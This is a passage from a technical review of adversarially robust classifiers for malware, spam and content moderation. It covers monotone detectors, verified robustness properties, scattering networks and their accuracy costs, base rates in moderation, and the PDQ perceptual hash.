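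Together they give g(a(P)) ≤ g(a(P′)). If P scores above the threshold, P′ does too, so the attacker's change doesn't evade detection. Gimenez and colleagues state this as the basis for detectors that are robust by design. It holds however much the attacker adds and however well they know the classifier. As with exact invariance, the guarantee covers every change in the threat model, but here the features may increase.

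The condition on the back end is easy to enforce. Fleshman and colleagues start with a linear classifier that flags a file when

w · x ≥ |b|,

where x lists the features, none of them negative, w lists their weights and |b| is the threshold. They require every weight to be at least zero, which a training program can ensure by replacing negative weights with zero after each step. Features typical of harmless files then get weights near zero. They still influence where training sets the threshold, but they can't lower a file's score. In the experiments, this constraint reduced successful evasion by added content to zero for spam and almost zero for malware.

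Meeting the condition on the front end requires knowing what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues tested detectors that used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features of Windows programs. Some EMBER features are proportions, which fall when an attacker adds other material. The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. With EMBER features, a monotone network still detected 71.5% of its programs under all eight attacks, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. The monotone back end gave no protection because the attacks could lower its inputs.

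They then chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. No attack succeeded against the monotone network with these features, but its AUC (the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one) was only 69.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary network using the same features had an AUC of 89.9%, and no attack succeeded against it either.

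In this test, choosing the features carefully was enough, and the monotone constraint only reduced accuracy. But the attackers saw only the detector's outputs and had 60 seconds per attack. An attacker who knew the ordinary network's weights might find additions that lower its score, whereas the theorem guarantees that no addition can lower the monotone network's score.

### Why the converse doesn't find the features

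Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. A short version of the argument uses the detector's verdict as the only feature. Let D(P) be 1 if a robust detector flags program P and 0 if it doesn't. Robustness means that no permitted change turns a 1 into a 0, so such changes can never lower D. A classifier whose only feature is D, and whose back end returns it unchanged, therefore satisfies both conditions of the theorem and agrees with the original detector on every program.

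(The published proof ranks programs by score instead of verdict. Strictly, this requires a detector whose score never falls, while the paper's definition of robustness only requires that the verdict doesn't switch to harmless.)

The construction requires a finished robust detector, so it can't help a designer build one. It does show that requiring monotonicity doesn't in itself limit how accurate a robust detector can be, because for any accurate robust detector, some monotone classifier is equally accurate. When a monotone detector performs badly, the cause must be its features, its training, or a threat model under which no robust detector does better.

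### Choosing features by hand

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined which changes an attacker could easily make to each kind of feature in an existing detector. The detector used reports from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The researchers kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories.

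Some features fitted the theorem as they were, because library imports, file operations and changes to system settings are easier to add than to remove. Other features needed rewriting:

- A trusted company's digital signature is evidence that a program is harmless, and an attacker can strip a signature but can't easily obtain one. The researchers therefore used the absence of each trusted signature as the feature.
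- Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. A separate feature for each packer would let an attacker switch one off by choosing another packer, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.
- An attacker can swap a library that loads at the start for the same library loaded later. One feature covers both cases, so the swap has no effect.

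They dropped network addresses, which an attacker can change by moving to another server. They also dropped short sequences of system calls, which an attacker can break up by inserting a harmless call.

About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained. The researchers trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and constrained them so that the score cannot fall when a feature rises. They tested on files scanned just after the training period, repeated this for five dates between March 2013 and June 2014, and averaged the results. This monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary classifier with all the features.

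Incer and colleagues call the 13-point difference the cost of security, but it reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the monotone classifier's smaller feature set. The experiment didn't include an ordinary classifier with the reduced features, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one did recovered most of the loss. With stricter thresholds to limit false alarms, the pair detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and additions can't hide those files. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, and an attacker can still evade it. Microsoft has used monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its antivirus service since late 2018.

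### Learning the features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues present ERDALT in the same paper as the theorem. It replaces part of this manual analysis with training, and needs examples of malware before and after an attack. Subtracting the old feature values from the new ones gives a vector δ that describes the change.

ERDALT passes the features through a linear layer L and then a monotone network. Training penalizes the layer whenever an attack lowers one of its outputs, so the layer learns to satisfy L(δ) ≥ 0 for every feature change δ in the example attacks. If an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx, and an output weights their counts by w₁ and w₂, that output changes by w₂ − w₁. The constraint therefore requires w₂ ≥ w₁. Equal weights produce the combined count that a human designer would have picked.

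Because the layer is linear, the effects of several transformations add up:

L(a(P′)) − L(a(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The monotone network then can't lower its score. This proves robustness only if the training examples include every change δ the attacker can produce, the layer satisfies the condition for all of them, and a finite list of such vectors covers every program. Appending bytes violates the last condition for byte shares because the change depends on file size. The guarantee also doesn't cover new transformations that an attacker invents, which is why Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only empirically robust.

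With 1,033 attack examples and EMBER features, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 96.0% of the malware it detected was still detected after the attacks. Without the linear layer, the AUC fell to 87.4% and the share still detected fell to 71.5%. With the layer but without the monotone constraint, the AUC was 94.3% and the share still detected was 91.0%.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers discarded every feature that any example attack had lowered, then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the rest. It reached an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack succeeded. Adversarial training gave boosted trees an AUC of 97.6%, and attacks failed on about 95% of the malware. All the attacks came from one software package, so these comparisons provide little evidence of how any of the methods would handle transformations the package lacks.

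### Sums and maximums

MalSets, a monotone detector that Herzog and colleagues designed for Android apps, loses less accuracy to the monotonicity constraint than the older designs they tested. Its main change is in how it combines evidence from many features.

Suppose a malicious Android app sends text messages and hides its icon, and an attacker adds a photo-editing library. The detector's inner layer gives these three features the values 3, 2 and −4. The detector flags an app if the combined value is at least 2.5.

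| Way of combining | Before the addition | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 |
| Maximum | max(3, 2) = 3 | max(3, 2, −4) = 3 |

If a classifier sums the values of an app's features, adding a library can cancel the evidence of harm and let the app through. Making the output layer's weights nonnegative doesn't help, because the sum falls before it reaches that layer. Taking the maximum instead of the sum prevents this, because adding a feature can't lower the maximum.

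But an output layer with negative weights can still undo this protection. Real networks have many channels like the one in the table. Suppose a second channel measures signs of harmlessness, and its value is 3 for the photo library and 0 for the other two features. If the output layer subtracts the second channel from the first, adding the photo library lowers the score from 3 to 0. With nonnegative weights in the output layer, a rise in the second channel can't lower the score.

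The same numbers show why the constraint reduces accuracy. A harmless photo app that sends pictures by text message has the features with values 3 and −4. The subtracting layer scores it 3 − 3 = 0 and correctly passes it, but a monotone layer that relies on the first channel scores it 3 and raises a false alarm.

### How MalSets works

DREBIN, a standard tool, describes each Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Earlier detectors usually keep about 10,000 of the most useful strings from the training data and ignore the rest. But 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year.

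MalSets processes an app in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns every string into a list of 3,072 numbers. The encoder stays fixed during training.
2. A small learned network turns each list into 200 channel values.
3. For each channel, the detector keeps the highest value from any string.
4. An output layer with nonnegative weights adds up the 200 results.

If S is the app's set of strings and o is the set an attacker adds, then step 3 gives

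r(S ∪ o) = max( r(S), r(o) ) ≥ r(S)

in every channel. The output layer preserves this order, so the score can't fall. The learned network in step 2 can be of any kind, because it processes each string separately and the attacker's strings can't affect the values of the existing ones. Taking the maximum doesn't reduce the detector to its single most suspicious string either, since up to 200 different strings can each supply the highest value in some channel.

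The test used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the 2021 apps and updated it every month with labels for 400 new apps. They tuned the detectors on apps from the first half of 2022 and reported results for the following 30 months.

The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The strongest attack used full knowledge of the model to insert whichever piece lowered the score most each time. The table gives each detector's F1 score on unaltered apps and the share of previously detected malware that got past it after the strongest attack. The F1 score accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, and its maximum is 100.

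| Detector | F1 | Evasion, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, which sums | 37.5 | 100% |
| Same, nonnegative output layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| Same, all layers nonnegative | 13.1 | 0% |
| Text encoder, sum, ordinary output layer | 37.8 | 100% |
| Text encoder, maximum, ordinary output layer | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Text encoder, sum, nonnegative output layer | 36.3 | 0% |
| MalSets: text encoder, maximum, nonnegative output layer | 38.4 | 0% |
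| Older monotone trees, after Incer and colleagues | 23.9 | 0% |

The 0% figures follow from the theorem, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly. The F1 scores are more informative. The nonnegative output layer lowered MalSets's F1 score by 9.7 points, or a fifth, but the constrained version still scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, most of which had no such constraint. It beat the older monotone trees by 14.5 points.

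None of these detectors is very accurate on this dataset. If MalSets raised as many false alarms as it missed malware samples, an F1 of 38.4 would mean that it missed 62% of the malware and that 62% of its alarms were false.

### Which layers need the constraint

In the standard network, constraining only the output layer lowered F1 by 20 points and stopped none of the strongest attacks. The network's first layer adds up positive and negative values, as in the three-feature example, so added code can cancel harmful evidence before the output layer sees it. Fleshman and colleagues had suggested that a network is protected if its last layer has nonnegative weights and nonnegative inputs. This network met that condition and failed, because inputs that stay above zero can still fall. (In their own implementation, Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer.)

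MalConv, one of the malware models, reads a program's raw bytes and first looks up a learned list of numbers for each byte value. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that this lookup step keeps the model from being monotone even if all the numbers are nonnegative. That would fit the result that evasion of the malware models fell to almost zero rather than exactly zero.

Summing with the text encoder and a nonnegative output layer stopped every attack. In that version, the network in step 2 replaces negative values with zero, so every string adds zero or more to each sum. However, many weak signals can build up in a large harmless app. Thirty strings worth 0.1 each add up to 3, as much as one strong sign of malware. Taking the maximum avoids this buildup, which may explain its 2.1-point advantage.

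The text encoder contributed less than the maximum did. A detector that used a fixed list of 100,000 strings instead of the encoder, along with the maximum and a nonnegative output layer, scored 40.5, slightly above MalSets. The monotone trees also improved with the longer list, from 23.9 to 28.2.

If a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. More strings help because they make this conflict less common. Herzog and colleagues found it for 32% of malware when the detector used 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with every string.

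The results above assume that altered malware never enters the training data. In practice, analysts would label some of it, and the detector would learn from it. When Herzog and colleagues simulated this, with every malicious app altered from the start of 2022, the evasion rate against the version with the ordinary output layer fell from 96.5% to 24.5%. That version's F1 was 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. When the attacker kept adding code until an app looked too harmless to be selected for labeling, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. Regular retraining is therefore a serious alternative, but it works less well against attackers who know how the operator picks apps to label.

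### Verified properties for spam and other security tasks

Attackers can change some features in both directions, which a monotone constraint doesn't cover. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers to satisfy other guarantees as well. These properties are "global", meaning that they hold for every possible input. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, certifies one input at a time. Besides monotonicity, the properties include:

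- *Stability*: changing one given feature to any value moves the score by at most a set amount.
- *High confidence*: if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing any one cheap feature can't clear it.
- *Redundancy*: to clear such an input, an attacker has to change features from at least two separate groups.
- *Small neighborhood*: if every feature changes only slightly, the score does too.

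The classifier is a set of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to the score. After each round of training, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates a required property. One classifier was trained to detect websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. The solver found that a site running three background tasks scored lower than the same site running one, although more tasks should look more suspicious. The program added a constraint that ruled out this error and retrained the classifier. If the solver proves that no such pair remains, the property holds for all inputs. The procedure can fail to find a classifier with the required property, but it succeeded for all 15 classifiers that Chen and colleagues reported.

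A classifier with all five properties detected 81.6% of Twitter spam accounts at a false positive rate of 2.4%, while ordinary boosted trees detected 87.0% at a false positive rate of 2.3%. For cryptocurrency mining, a classifier with four properties still caught every malicious site, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%.

For spam links on Twitter, the high-confidence property lowered detection from 99.0% to 97.6% and raised false positives from 1.5% to 5.4%. Leaving out the features that a spammer can easily change would have lowered detection to 79.9%, so a designer may not have to choose between trusting a weak feature fully and discarding it. The extra training took a median of three days on this dataset, compared with about a minute for ordinary trees.

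Monotonicity alone reduced performance very little here. Monotone boosted trees detected 86.7% of spam accounts at a 2.7% false positive rate, close to the ordinary trees' results, whereas detection fell by 13 percentage points in Incer and colleagues' work on malware. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that the constraint applied to only 6 of the 15 account features, which also made its guarantee weaker.

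Some of the constraints also make evasion expensive rather than technically impossible. An account with more followers can only look less suspicious, so a spammer can lower the score by buying followers. Chen and colleagues examined 6,125 offers on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts with longer names. The value of such a constraint therefore depends on how prices change.

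### Removal, disguise and poisoned data

The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who removes or hides harmful features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that both are feasible for Android malware but leave them out of their threat model. Fleshman and colleagues exclude spam rewritten from scratch and packed malware. Packing can hide harmful code from a scanner, so the feature values the scanner sees may fall even though the malware behaves the same way.

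The usual response to packing is to run the program and record what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone models to the resulting logs. A new log line can't lower the score, so later harmless activity can't offset earlier suspicious activity, and a program stays flagged once its score passes the threshold. This makes the models suitable for monitoring a program while it runs on a user's computer.

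Gimenez and colleagues point out that malware can check whether it is running in a sandbox. If it then does nothing harmful, the log of that run has no harmful lines and the score stays low. This evasion also weakens the features that Incer and colleagues took from sandbox reports. Those researchers assumed that an attacker can't easily remove a file operation the malware needs, but the attacker only has to delay it until the test is over.

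Poisoned training data can defeat a monotone classifier without violating its guarantee. Suppose an attacker publishes many harmless apps that contain a string typical of their malware. To avoid false alarms, training will lower the weight of that string, possibly to zero. The classifier is still monotone, but the malware now scores too low to be flagged. The guarantee only ensures that a flagged file stays flagged when content is added. Incer and colleagues assume that attackers haven't influenced the training data, and Herzog and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

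### Why monotone scores suit language poorly

Malware is still harmful after someone adds a photo library to it, but adding words to a sentence can change its purpose. "I will burn your house down" is a threat, but a news report may quote the whole sentence, as in "The court heard that the defendant wrote, 'I will burn your house down.'" Someone who received the threat may also quote it when asking for help.

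A monotone filter that flags the threat must also flag the report and the request for help, because both contain the full threat and add to it. It can pass either of them only by passing the threat as well. No amount of training data can remove this error. Herzog and colleagues found the same conflict between malicious apps and harmless ones that contain all their features. In language, though, the conflict follows from how people use quotation, and a richer set of features won't resolve it.

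The theorem also restricts the choice of features. Single words satisfy it because inserting text never removes them. A sender can break up a phrase, however, by inserting a word in the middle, just as an inserted system call breaks up a sequence of calls. A designer could instead check for certain words in a certain order, with any number of words between them. Insertions can't remove such patterns, but a long harmless document will contain many of them by chance.

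Splitting a message into passages and using the highest passage score helps against padding at the end. Herzog and colleagues note that an earlier spam filter similarly divided emails into segments, but that words added inside a segment could still lower that segment's score.

A moderation system could use a second classifier to check the context of flagged messages and clear quotations and news reports. The combined system would make fewer mistakes on honest messages, but it would no longer be monotone. A sender could present a real threat as a quotation, and the protection would depend on whether the second classifier can recognize a false context. Human reviewers could make that judgment instead, but they would have to check every quotation the filter flags.

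Monotone filters fit best where added text rarely changes whether a message is harmful. Bulk advertising comes close, because an offer with a paragraph of office talk below it is still spam, and few legitimate emails reproduce a whole advertisement. For threats, hate speech and requests to an AI system, the surrounding words often determine whether the content is harmful. A filter whose score can't fall in response to those words will flag many people who report, discuss or oppose harmful content.

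## What fixed components cost when nobody is attacking

Most of the material a filter checks is harmless and unaltered. A fixed front end can only discard information about these inputs, so it cannot raise the best accuracy achievable with unlimited training data. The best evidence of how much accuracy it loses in practice comes from scattering networks, which researchers have tested on standard image collections since 2011.

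### From digits to photographs

Scattering matched or beat the best methods of its time on handwritten digits and on textures. Bruna and Mallat trained only a standard classifier on the fixed features. With all 60,000 MNIST training images, its error rate was 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for a convolutional network that learned its own filters. On CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials in varying light, the error rate was 0.2%, down from 1.5% for the best earlier method.

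Photographs of objects were harder. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) added wavelets that act across orientations and reached 82.3% on CIFAR-10, when the best learned network had 91.8%. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) raised the scattering figure to 84.7% with a larger classifier, but learned networks had by then reached 96.0%. The ImageNet figure for scattering in the table comes from *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019). All figures are percentages of correct answers.

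| Images | Training images | Fixed scattering | Best published alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | 99.57 | 99.47 |
| USPS digits | 7,291 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| CUReT textures | 2,806 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 56.8 | 65.4 |
| Caltech-101 | About 3,000 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Caltech-256 | About 7,700 | 43.6 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 42.0 | 78.3 |

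The alternatives all date from 2018 or earlier, and learned networks have improved since. The ordinary reference model in *VanillaBench* misclassifies 0.56% of CIFAR-10 images. The error rate with the best fully fixed features is 15.3%, about 27 times as high.

A fixed front end doesn't necessarily make the whole system small, either. The classifier that scored 84.7% has three hidden layers of 11,000 units. If it takes all 15,552 scattering coefficients as input, it has about 410 million learned weights, compared with 36.5 million for a learned network that scores 96%.

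### Why photographs are harder

Bruna and Mallat suggested that objects vary in ways that no simple group of transformations describes. Shifts and rotations each form such a group, in which a few numbers specify each transformation and another transformation undoes it. Two people's handwritten threes differ mainly by shifts and slight bending, which scattering handles well. But one chair may have four legs and another a swivel base, and no shift, rotation or slight bending turns one into the other. Photographs also contain clutter unrelated to the object.

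A designer can build a scattering network for any group that can be written down, but Oyallon and Mallat note that the hard part is finding out which groups matter. Their results fit this account, since handling rotations as well as shifts raised accuracy by 4.5 points on Caltech-101 but only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, where most of the gap remained.

*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2014) compared two layers of scattering with the first two layers of a network trained on ImageNet. Scattering scored 68.8% on Caltech-101 and 34.6% on Caltech-256, while the learned layers scored 66.2% and 39.6%. All seven layers of the learned network reached 85.5% and 72.6%, but adding a third layer of wavelets didn't reduce errors. Most of the loss therefore comes from the lack of later learned layers, which suggests using fixed components only in the early layers.

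### Learning the rest of the network

The table compares several hybrids, which keep fixed wavelets but learn other layers, with ordinary learned networks. The CIFAR-10 results come from *A Learnable ScatterNet* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2019), which also lists published figures for the wide ResNet. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on 50,000 images and the ImageNet networks on 1.2 million.

| Task | Design | Accuracy | Learned parameters |
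|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Scattering, learned dictionary, classifier | 59.2% | 4 million plus the classifier |
| ImageNet | Scattering, then a 10-layer ResNet | 68.7% | 12.8 million |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (fully learned) | 56.9% | 61 million |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 (fully learned) | 68.9% | 11.7 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Scattering, then 4 learned layers | 89.4% | 2.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Same, with learned mixing inside the scattering | 91.1% | 2.7 million |
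| CIFAR-10 | Same, with a learned layer in front as well | 93.0% | 4.3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet (fully learned) | 96.1% | 36.5 million |

Replacing the early layers of a modest-sized ResNet with a fixed scattering transform lowers its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points. The larger ResNet-200, with 64.7 million parameters, had already reached 78.3%, and this result does not show how much accuracy larger networks would lose from the same change.

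The learned dictionary gives the best evidence about what fixed features lack. It contains 2,048 patterns of scattering coefficients, and the network describes each position in the image as a combination of a few of them. If β is the list of coefficients at one position (after a learned step that shortens it) and the columns of D are the patterns, the network looks for nonnegative amounts α that minimize

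½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ αᵢ.

The second term penalizes using many patterns, and training adjusts both D and λ to improve the classification. Zarka and colleagues found that only about 4% of the amounts were above zero, and that the approximation Dα differed from β by about half of β's norm. Yet accuracy rose from 42.0% to 59.2%. When the classifier received only Dα, which has no more entries than β, accuracy was 56.9%, so most of the gain came from discarding the part of the fixed representation that Dα leaves out. That part seems to be mostly clutter and variation within classes, and the network needed labels to identify it.

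Each wavelet layer produces many channels, one for each kind of wavelet response, and learned mixing uses a learned matrix to combine the channels at each position before the next layer. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020), a linear classifier on ordinary scattering features classified 27.0% of ImageNet images correctly. With the wavelets still fixed, learned mixing raised this to 57.7%, and adding a learned thresholding step after each mixing raised it to 70.3%, slightly above ResNet-18.

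Minskiy and Bober (2022), in *Efficient Hybrid Network*, fed scattering features into the EfficientNet-B0 network alongside its learned features. The hybrid beat the unmodified network by 2 to 6 points of mean average precision on all four classification tasks they tried. Both networks were trained without the pretraining that most users of such networks rely on.

Computing the fixed features takes little time. On a Titan X graphics card, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues processed 128 color images of 256 by 256 pixels in 1.73 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds each. Because the features never change, developers can also compute them once and reuse them throughout training.

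### Which versions keep the stability proof

If all the learning happens after the complete scattering transform, as with the 10-layer ResNet and the learned dictionary, Mallat's theorems still hold for the learned part's input. But they don't prevent an attack from changing the classifier's decision. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues fooled even a linear classifier on scattering features with a simple gradient attack.

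Cotter and Kingsbury point out that mixing between layers can preserve the deformation bound if the mixing matrices are nonexpansive. A matrix that combines channels at a single position gives the same result whether the deformation comes before or after it, and a nonexpansive one doesn't enlarge the difference between two signals. However, they train with ordinary weight decay, which keeps weights small but doesn't ensure that the matrices are nonexpansive. Their best network also starts with a learned layer, so any proof would start from that layer's output, not the pixels. The version that keeps the proof without further conditions scores 3.6 points lower.

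*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* comes closer, because its training keeps the learned matrices almost exactly orthogonal, with stretching factors between 0.99 and 1.01. But before each mixing step, the network divides every channel by its standard deviation over the training data. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the division makes any change in the channel ten times larger. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is still finite but may be far above 1.

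Tunable wavelets keep the wavelet shape and let training adjust a few numbers for each filter. Training could then raise the sum of the filters' squared responses above 1 at some frequency, which would break the nonexpansive bound. A designer can restore the bound afterward by computing the largest sum and scaling all the filters down. The deformation theorem's guarantee is harder to restore because the theorem assumes that all the filters are scaled and rotated copies of a single wavelet.

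Minskiy and Bober's design has no such guarantee. The raw pixels also reach the learned layers directly, so an attacker can ignore the scattering features and target those layers through the pixels.

### Few labels and private data

Fixed features help most when labels are scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn from examples that a shifted object is the same object. With 300 labeled digits, scattering had an error rate of 4.7% and a learned convolutional network 7.2%. On CIFAR-10, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues compared a hybrid with a similar learned network at several sizes of training set:

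| Labeled images | Hybrid | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% |

*Efficient Convolutional Network Learning using Parametric Log based Dual-Tree Wavelet ScatterNet* (2017) also found lower error on small datasets and similar error on large ones, using a different family of wavelets. In *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021), tunable wavelets beat fixed ones when there were few labels and the classifier was linear, while filters that training could change pixel by pixel did worst.

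The most recent results are consistent with the earlier ones. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) started a network as an exact scattering transform, then trained all its filters while penalizing large departures from their starting values. When training data were extremely limited, this network beat both fixed scattering and the same network with a random start. They also proved a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with R/√M, where R is how far the parameters moved and M is the number of training images. Halving the movement therefore gives roughly the same bound with a quarter of the images. On the least texture-like of their four datasets, a design with fixed wavelets and learned mixing overtook theirs as the amount of training data grew.

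These comparisons mostly involve networks trained from scratch. A developer with few labels can usually start from a network pretrained on millions of other images, which removes the advantage of fixed components. On Caltech-101, with 30 labeled images per class, a seven-layer network pretrained on ImageNet scored 85.5% in 2014, while two-layer scattering scored 68.8%. Pretrained networks have improved far more than scattering since then. The small-data argument for fixed components is therefore strongest for unusual kinds of input for which no good pretrained network exists.

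A similar result holds for *differential privacy*, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. Developers usually enforce it by adding noise during training, which makes learning harder. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) found that, at moderate privacy levels, simple models trained on fixed scattering features beat networks trained from pixels. The networks needed either much more private data or features learned from similar public images to do better.

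### Why average accuracy misstates the cost

The accuracies above weight every image or every class equally, and most of the benchmarks have classes of similar size. The messages a safety filter checks are much less balanced. For example, if a service handles 10 million messages a day and 0.1% are harmful, the filter checks 10,000 harmful messages and 9,990,000 harmless ones.

Suppose a filter checks 10 million messages a day, 10,000 of them harmful. If a fixed component raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the filter flags 9,990 more harmless messages a day. If it catches 9,000 of the harmful messages in both cases, the share of its flags that are correct falls from 15.3% to 13.1%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than either version.

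Accuracy on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples doesn't show whether a loss is mild or severe. A 1-point drop could mean that the filter misses another 2% of harmful inputs, or that it flags another 2% of harmless ones. At this service, the first would let through 200 more harmful messages a day, while the second would flag 199,800 more harmless ones.

The average false positive rate also doesn't show whose messages are wrongly flagged. Suppose 2% of the harmless messages are in Russian, and a rule that converts look-alike letters to Latin raises the false positive rate on those messages from 0.5% to 5.5% without affecting the rest. The overall rate again rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, but all 9,990 additional flags are on messages written in Russian.

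To compare two classifiers fairly, developers should set their thresholds so that both flag the same share of harmless inputs, then measure how much harmful material each one catches. The test set has to be large, because distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6% by two standard errors takes about 44,000 harmless examples per classifier if the two are tested on separate samples. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images in total.

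Few studies of fixed components report their losses this way. In the table below, only Incer and colleagues' monotone trees come close to a comparison at a fixed false positive rate. The last column doesn't rank the designs, because a point of accuracy on ten kinds of photograph, a point of malware detection and a point of F1 are different quantities. Some light designs, such as Shill and Nandi's smaller look-alike table, may lose almost no performance.

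| Design | Measure | Without | With | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: fully fixed scattering features | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 84.7 | 11.3 |
| Images: scattering for the early layers only | Accuracy on ImageNet | 68.9 | 68.7 | 0.2 |
| Images: noise of 0.1 added to scattering | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 20.1 |
| Text: word clusters | Average accuracy on six language tasks | 86.2 | 76.1 | 10.1 |
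| Malware: monotone trees with fewer features | Detection at about 1% false positives | 74.6 | 61.9 | 12.7 |
| Malware: nonnegative output layer in MalSets | F1 on Android apps | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 |

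## Fixed and learned parts in deployed moderation and security systems

Deployed systems usually run several checks on each item. The fixed parts prepare the input, compare it with known material, or restrict what a learned model can do.

### One post through a moderation system

Suppose somebody uploads a picture with a caption to a social network. A typical system handles the post in five stages:

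| Stage | What happens | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Software decodes and resizes the picture and cleans the caption's characters | Fixed |
| Matching | Software compares the picture with known harmful pictures | Usually a fixed method, with a list that people keep extending |
| Classification | Models score the picture and caption for each kind of harm | Learned |
| Thresholds | High scores lead to removal, and middling ones to review | A fixed rule, with cutoffs that operators choose from data |
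| Human review | A moderator looks at the post and decides | Neither |

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes detecting known harmful material from identifying new material. Most platforms automate at least some of the detection of known material, because there is too much for people to check. Some leave identifying new material to human moderators, often with automated help.

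Each layer can catch some of what the others miss. Suppose 60% of harmful uploads are copies of known pictures, matching catches 95% of those copies, and a classifier catches 70% of what matching misses. Together they catch 87% of harmful uploads. If senders alter every copy enough to defeat matching, the rate falls to 70%, provided the alterations don't also fool the classifier.

Whether a guarantee for one layer also holds for the whole system depends on how the system combines the layers' outputs. If any layer can flag a post by itself, a proof that matching will catch certain variants also covers the system, because no other layer can reverse that flag. If a further model weighs all the scores together, a low score from another layer can outweigh a high score from the layer with the guarantee. Human reviewers who can clear flagged posts reduce false positives, but the guarantee then no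 longer covers the whole system.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

A hash function turns a file into a short code, called its hash. A cryptographic hash function gives a picture an unrelated code if even one pixel changes, so it can find only exact copies. A *perceptual* hash function gives similar pictures similar codes. Facebook, now Meta, released one called PDQ in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, explain that the company uses such technology to find duplicates of content it has already identified as harmful.

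pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation of an independent version of PDQ, describes five steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to grayscale with a weighted sum of red, green and blue.
3. Blur it by averaging neighboring pixels, and reduce it to 64 by 64.
4. Apply a frequency transform and keep the 16 by 16 block of numbers for the coarsest patterns.
5. Turn each of these 256 numbers into a 1 if it is above their median and a 0 otherwise.

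The transform in step 4 is the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. Apart from a scaling factor, it computes

B(k, l) = Σ A(i, j) · cos(πk(2i + 1)/128) · cos(πl(2j + 1)/128),

where A(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all 64 × 64 pixels. B(k, l) measures how strongly the picture resembles a pattern with k half-waves from top to bottom and l from left to right. Small values of k and l describe the broad layout of light and dark, and large ones describe fine detail, which PDQ discards.

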